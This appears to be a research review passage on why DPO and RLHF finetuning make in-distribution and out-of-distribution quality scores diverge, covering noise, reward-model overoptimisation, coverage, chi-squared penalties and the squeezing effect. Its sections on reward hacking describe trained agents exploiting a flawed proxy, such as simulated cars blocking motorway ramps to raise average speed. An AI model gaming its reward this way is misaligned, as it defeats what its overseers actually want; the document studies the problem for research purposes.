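### What noise cannot explain

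On average, independent noise multiplies the true correlation by a number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a positive correlation but cannot make it negative. In a single small dataset, however, noise can reverse the sign. Saccenti and colleagues describe five samples of fish extract in which the correlation between two chemical signals could fall anywhere from −1 to 1, depending on which of several repeated measurements they used for each sample.

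Choosing the turning point after seeing the data can also create a false decline. Suppose a model's true win rate stays level over ten checkpoints, each measured independently with a standard error of 2.2 points. On average, the highest of the ten measurements will be about 3.4 points above the true value. Splitting the run at that checkpoint will make win rate seem to fall afterwards, and if ranking accuracy is still rising, the two will appear to move in opposite directions.

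Errors that push the two scores in opposite directions can turn a positive correlation negative even in large samples. A plot of the generalisation gap against the out-of-distribution score has this problem, because overestimating that score lowers the gap by the same amount.

Some of the reported reversals are too consistent to be explained this way. In the Reddit experiments, win rate rose and then fell under all three losses and across many configurations. The correlation of −0.78 across 17 runs in *ECHO* has an approximate 95% interval of −0.92 to −0.48, although a few failed runs may have strengthened the correlation. The single run by Chen and colleagues fits this pattern but would be weak evidence on its own. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, online training against a learned reward model raised the learned reward while the judge's reward fell.

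These reversals are all between different metrics. The closest thing to a test with a single metric at growing distance comes from the same paper, which trained models for three rounds. Each round started from the previous round's model and used new answers labelled by the judge. RPO is the paper's own method, here in its "backward" form. The win rates are against the original starting model.

| Model and method | Test prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
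|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DPO | LMSYS | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| 8B, DPO | AlpacaEval | 68.6% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| 70B, offline RPO | LMSYS | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| 70B, offline RPO | AlpacaEval | 79.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| 70B, online RPO | LMSYS | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| 70B, online RPO | AlpacaEval | 85.5% | 88.0% | 93.8% |

In-distribution and out-of-distribution win rates both rose in every round, so they can keep rising together through repeated training. However, three points per sequence are too few to reveal whether the pattern gradually weakens. The same judge also labelled the training data and scored the outputs, so training could not overoptimise an imperfect proxy for that judge.

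### Checks for a convincing study

A study that claims the correlation breaks down with distance would need to rule out these artefacts. The following checks would cover most of them:

- Use the same metric and the same judge on both datasets. A second judge with different tastes would help to expose shared bias.
- Train with several seeds, and calculate intervals by resampling whole runs, since checkpoints from the same run are not independent.
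- Report the correlation within runs as well as the pooled one, and the correlation between changes as well as between levels.
- Group checkpoints into bins of equal KL width, fixed before looking at the scores. Otherwise a late bin may cover much less movement than an early one.
- Give the spread and reliability of both scores in every bin. Equal bins do not guarantee equal spread: if quality rises with the square root of KL distance, it improves over four times as much between 0 and 4 as between 16 and 20.
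- Report the correlation corrected for noise next to the raw one. The correction divides by the attenuation factor, so it also magnifies chance errors, and Saccenti and colleagues warn that the result can even exceed 1.

A researcher can test the noise explanation on the same data by recalculating the correlation for early checkpoints whose true scores differ as little as those of the late ones. If the correlation drops to the late value, the smaller spread in scores is enough to explain the weakening of the correlation. If it stays high, distance from the starting model remains a plausible cause.

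## Explanations from the theory of optimisation

Measurement error can weaken a correlation, but it doesn't easily explain why win rate often rises and then falls in DPO experiments. Theory offers several possible reasons. The scores may stop changing linearly, the learned reward may be inaccurate for unusual answers, the training data may cover too little of what the model now writes, or DPO's updates may shift probability towards answers that nobody chose. These mechanisms can operate together, but they imply different results for unfamiliar prompts and for RLHF.

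### Why almost any two scores agree near the start

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time. Let $\delta$ be a small change in the weights, $f$ the in-distribution score and $g$ the out-of-distribution score. Then, approximately,

$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f\cdot\delta,\qquad \Delta g\approx\nabla g\cdot\delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast $f$ changes with each weight. Early in a smooth run, the weights keep moving in roughly the same direction, so both scores change in proportion to the distance travelled. If one plots the scores against each other, the checkpoints fall on a straight line, and the correlation is close to 1 or −1 unless one of the slopes is zero.

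A high correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores near the starting model is weak evidence of a shared cause, because two scores that share a trend can correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Comparing many small changes in different directions is more informative. If $\delta$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the two changes equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

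$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta f,\Delta g)=\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla f\|\,\|\nabla g\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between the two scores' gradients is 1 if the same changes improve both scores equally efficiently, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. A researcher could approximate it with many short runs on different batches of data, but real updates favour some directions over others, so the result would be a weighted version of the cosine.

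*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that penalising distance from the pretrained model can keep finetuning within the range where the straight-line approximation holds. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) similarly restricts its analysis to a limited number of steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. Neither restriction guarantees that an ordinary DPO run stays in this range throughout.

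The approximation also gives a prediction for unfamiliar prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down the effect of one training step on prompt $x_u$ on the model's log-probabilities for another prompt $x_o$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the direction in which the loss pushes the model's output on the training example, $A$ depends on the model's current probabilities, and $K$ measures how similarly the network treats the two prompts. They illustrate the role of $K$ with handwritten digits. A training step on a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly affects its predictions for digits that look different. By the same logic, the score on very different prompts should barely change, rather than fall.

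*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses shared vocabulary as a stand-in for this similarity. It argues that texts with many words in common update overlapping sets of weights, while texts with few have nearly orthogonal gradients. But shared wording may not be enough to make gradients similar. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two supervised finetuning datasets with identical answers but differently framed prompts. The error signals were similar within each dataset, but orthogonal or opposed between the two.

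### A turning point without any change in training

An invented example shows how a near-perfect correlation can reverse. Suppose that over training time $t$, finetuning improves general quality, $q=1-e^{-t}$, quickly at first and then more slowly, while the model's reliance on a shortcut, $s=0.2t$, grows steadily. The shortcut raises the in-distribution score, $q+s$, but lowers the out-of-distribution score, $q-2.5s^2$. The last column assumes that training can change only $q$ and $s$.

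| Time $t$ | In-distribution score | Out-of-distribution score | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.46 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The correlation between the scores is 0.99 over the first three rows and −0.87 over the last three. The model relies on the shortcut from the first step, but at first the gains in quality outweigh the harm from the shortcut. The out-of-distribution score peaks at about $t=1.33$, when the gains and the harm are equal.

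The cosine reaches zero earlier, at $t=1$. For a while after that, both scores still rise along this run, although small random changes to $q$ and $s$ would tend to move the scores in opposite directions. If the out-of-distribution score were $q-s$ instead, the cosine would be zero from the beginning, yet the two scores would rise together until $t=1.6$.

Within a smooth run without noise, the correlation over a very short stretch changes abruptly from 1 before the peak to −1 after it. A study that finds a gradual decline has probably averaged over long stretches, mixed several runs or measured the scores with noise.

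### How a learned reward wears out

The local argument can't predict when a score will change direction. Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that could, in an artificial setting where the true standard was known. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

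With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how much the score gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The score peaks, where its slope is zero, at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

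The position of the peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to $\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak is at a KL distance of about 20, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves it to about 106.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers and then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so, as they note, it probably doesn't hold near the starting model. It can therefore describe the later decline but is little help in judging whether scores agree early on.

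Gao and colleagues also suggest what the coefficients mean. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers with high learned rewards then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of the apparent gain is real. But the true reward still rises whenever the learned one does, so this kind of noise can explain a smaller $\alpha$ but not a decline in the true reward. They attribute the decline, and so $\beta$, mainly to the reward model's mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but extra length might not help beyond a certain point.

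The experiments fit this account. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ in reinforcement learning, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. The size of the language model mattered less, since the gold scores of models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

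The analysis so far concerns new answers to familiar kinds of prompts. If the same formula held separately for unfamiliar prompts, a reward model that was less accurate on them would mean a larger $\beta$ and an earlier peak in true quality. With the made-up values above, true quality would rise until a KL distance of 106 on familiar prompts, but would start to fall at 20 on unfamiliar ones. Between those distances, even a perfect measure of in-distribution quality would wrongly suggest that out-of-distribution quality was still improving. Nobody has fitted the formula to both kinds of prompts in the same run.

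More preference data should push the peak back, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives an upper limit on the improvement in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support within a KL distance of $K$:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The paper treats $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. With 65,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the limit stops rising at a KL distance of about 12. With $p=0.01$, it stops at about 7. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to either figure.

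The paper tested how the best gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learned reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted sampled answers, and did not train a new language model.

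### A correlation that belongs to the starting model

Training on a learned reward can lower the true reward even when the learned reward is good on average. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if a model can choose answers with any probabilities, then for almost any imperfect reward, some change to the model raises that reward but lowers the true one. The exceptions are trivial, such as a constant reward.

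Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a learned reward by its correlation with the true reward over the starting model's behaviour, and require only that this correlation, $r$, be positive. They define reward hacking as optimising such a reward and ending with a lower true reward than the starting model had. This is a stricter condition than overoptimisation, because a model's true reward can fall from its peak and still be higher than it was at the start.

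One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. After training to maximise average speed, the automated cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps stood still.

Their correlation is across the answers of a single model, whereas most correlations discussed so far are across checkpoints. A small example connects the two. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. The table shows the ideal result of RLHF for different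 strengths $\beta$ of the KL penalty, assuming spurious scores of 0, 0 and 1.

| Penalty | KL distance | Learned reward | True quality | Correlation over the model's answers | Share of third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 9% |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.75 | 23% |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 | −1.00 | 86% |

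At first, training mainly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which improves quality. Later, it shifts probability mainly to the rare third answer, which lowers quality. In this ideal form of RLHF, slightly weakening the penalty changes true quality in proportion to the covariance between learned reward and true quality over the model's current answers, so quality peaks where that covariance reaches zero. A developer who measured the correlation only on the starting model's answers would get 0.82, which would not reveal that quality later falls.

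*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, if a single setting controls a family of models, the true reward either moves in one direction as the setting increases or changes direction exactly once. A real training run does not have to follow such a family, so its scores can change direction more than once.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true reward. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{learned}}$ be the changes in the two average rewards since the start, each divided by its standard deviation over the starting model's answers. Then

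$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{learned}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is another measure of distance from the starting model. The guarantee weakens when this distance grows faster than the learned reward. In the three-answer example, the guarantee gives lower bounds on true quality of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.44 for the three penalties, close to the actual values of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.47.

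By the same inequality, if $r$ were 0.5 on unfamiliar prompts, with the same distance and the same rise in learned reward, the guaranteed improvement would already be gone at $\beta=0.05$. Quality could still improve, but the correlation at the start would no longer rule out a decline.

Nobody can calculate $r$ without knowing the true reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that gives answers the starting model never gives. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation measured on the starting model's behaviour doesn't limit how bad such answers could be.

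### Coverage, and why a KL penalty may be too weak

DPO has no separate reward model, but its training data are limited in the same way. Suppose the stored pairs were sampled from the starting model, and one in a thousand of its answers is of a certain kind. Then 10,000 pairs will contain about 20 such answers. If the finetuned model comes to write only that kind of answer, the quality of its output depends on what it learned from those 20 examples.

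Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over a model's own answers. It equals $\chi^2+1$, which would be 1,000 in this example. The number of comparisons needed to match a given model's performance to within a fixed margin grows in proportion to that model's coefficient.

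KL distance can miss poor coverage because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. If a bad answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL distance rises by only about 0.006, but $\chi^2$ rises by about 1. In best-of-$n$ sampling, by this report's calculation, going from 16 to 1,000 samples raises KL distance from 1.8 to 5.9 and $\chi^2$ from about 7 to about 500.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose χPO, which replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and limits extreme values. The extra term heavily penalises very large increases in probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, an ideal model under an ordinary KL penalty can make an answer about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as probable as before. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

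They also construct a case in which DPO learns extremely slowly whatever the value of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ lets it overfit, and a large one keeps it too close to the starting model. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$ and χPO's in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would halve DPO's error but cut χPO's by a factor of about 32. They designed this case to be hard for DPO, so it doesn't show that DPO usually learns this slowly.

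Their experiment on Reddit summaries is closer to practice. It gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| Method | After one epoch | After two epochs | After four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| χPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 48.0% ± 1.6 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.005$ | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| χPO, $\beta=0.005$ | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

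χPO and DPO perform equally well at their best settings, so χPO mostly helps when $\beta$ is badly chosen or training runs too long. Even then it helps only partly, since its score also fell by about eight points between two and four epochs at the higher $\beta$. The same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so comparing them at equal distance from the reference model would show whether the shape of the penalty matters or only its strength.

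In the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, switching from a KL penalty to a chi-squared penalty mattered less. Training without a penalty lowered the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. This difference is small, since results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 over five seeds.

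Both penalties restrict how far the model moves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not correct the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs have succeeded without a KL penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards.

Data coverage affects DPO and RLHF differently. A reward model must extrapolate to score answers unlike any in its data. RLHF then favours answers that the reward model overrates, but its KL penalty applies to everything the language model writes during training. DPO's loss depends only on the stored answers, so it can reach its minimum while the model shifts probability to answers that appear in no preference pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that any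 model that ideal PPO can produce from a learned reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that some models that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced by PPO in this way.

Their counterexample is a model that gives the preferred answer 10% of the time. The rest of the time, it gives an answer that appears in no comparison and that the starting model never gives. This model minimises the DPO loss, but PPO's penalty rules it out. A real language model gives almost every answer some probability, so the difference between DPO and PPO is less absolute. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that appeared in no comparison from 0.11 to 0.23.

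These results assume the prompts come from a single source. They give no guarantee for prompts from another source, even if the model's answers to those prompts have hardly changed.

### The squeezing effect

Coverage explains why DPO's loss allows probability to move to unseen answers, but not where it goes. Ren and Sutherland attribute where it goes to the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. At each position, a language model assigns every possible next token a number called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Lowering one token's probability by gradient descent also raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

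Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one large step, applied directly to the logits with a learning rate of 1, lowers the probability of the last token.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D loses less than one point, but A gains more than ten, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when another model or a person wrote the stored answers.

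This explanation leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers were single tokens following the same prompt, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel exactly, and the preferred token would always gain probability. In longer answers, the tokens after the first difference follow different text, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated for longer answers, and their proof covers only the simple case.

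Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less probable, though the rejected answers fell faster. They also took the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, and the sum of these rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. They suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens may explain why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat phrases.

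Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trained a toy network with four prompts and ten answers. The preferred answers first became more probable, then less, while answers outside the training pairs gained probability. They explain this by showing that the loss becomes much more sensitive to the probability of the rejected answer than to that of the preferred one. If the preferred answer is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the slope for the rejected answer is ten times as steep. But when the slopes are measured against log-probabilities instead, they are always equal and opposite, so the imbalance must also depend on how the network turns weights into probabilities.

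Win rate can rise while the preferred answers become less probable, as in the Reddit experiments. If the answers that gain probability are good, squeezing may barely lower win rate and mainly reduce the variety of answers.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected answers in supervised finetuning before DPO, so that they are not so unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47% against the usual recipe. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The result supports the squeezing explanation, but better coverage could also explain the gain, because the extra training brings the starting model closer to the stored answers.

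### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each explanation predicts when it operates alone. The predictions for prompt shift are extrapolations, because most of the theory assumes a single source of prompts.

| Explanation | Prompt shift | Response shift | DPO and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local argument | Strong correlation early, of either sign; little change on very different prompts | The same | No difference |
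| Errors in the learned reward | Quality peaks earlier where the reward is less accurate | Quality falls as answers move away from the labelled ones | Decline in both, at different distances |
| Poor coverage | No guarantee, even for small changes | Decline when the model favours answers rare in the data | DPO more exposed, because its loss ignores unseen answers |
| Squeezing | Spreads to prompts the network treats as similar | Stored answers lose probability, even preferred ones | Mainly DPO on stored answers |

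Under both the coverage and squeezing explanations, training on new answers from the current model should help, because these answers cover what the model now writes and are rarely very improbable. In the 2026 experiments of He and colleagues, the curves for online DPO and RLHF were nearly the same, which fits both explanations equally well.

Label quality separates these cases better. If the main problem is an inaccurate reward, new answers labelled by the same reward model should only delay the decline, while accurate new labels should remove much of it. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and a KL distance of 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 4.3. The calculation assumes that the coefficients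 stay the same and that the distances add up. If the main problem is squeezing, there is no reason to expect better labels alone to help this much.

Very short answers offer another way to test whether squeezing causes the gap. When the answers to a prompt are one token each, the side effects that cause squeezing cancel, but coverage can still be poor and the model can still learn a shortcut. In the hotel experiments, the model only had to choose between two options, and DPO still produced a large gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so squeezing is unlikely to cause every such gap. Tie training narrowed the gap in these experiments by changing which features the model relied on, without limiting how far the model moved.

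For prompt shift, it would be most useful to measure win rate and KL distance on both Reddit posts and news articles at every checkpoint of one run. If the news win rate levelled off while KL distance on news stayed small, training on Reddit would have stopped affecting the news summaries. If the news win rate peaked and fell while the Reddit win rate was still rising, the learned reward or the data's coverage would be the more likely cause. If the news summaries became less varied but their win rate changed little, that would suggest squeezing.
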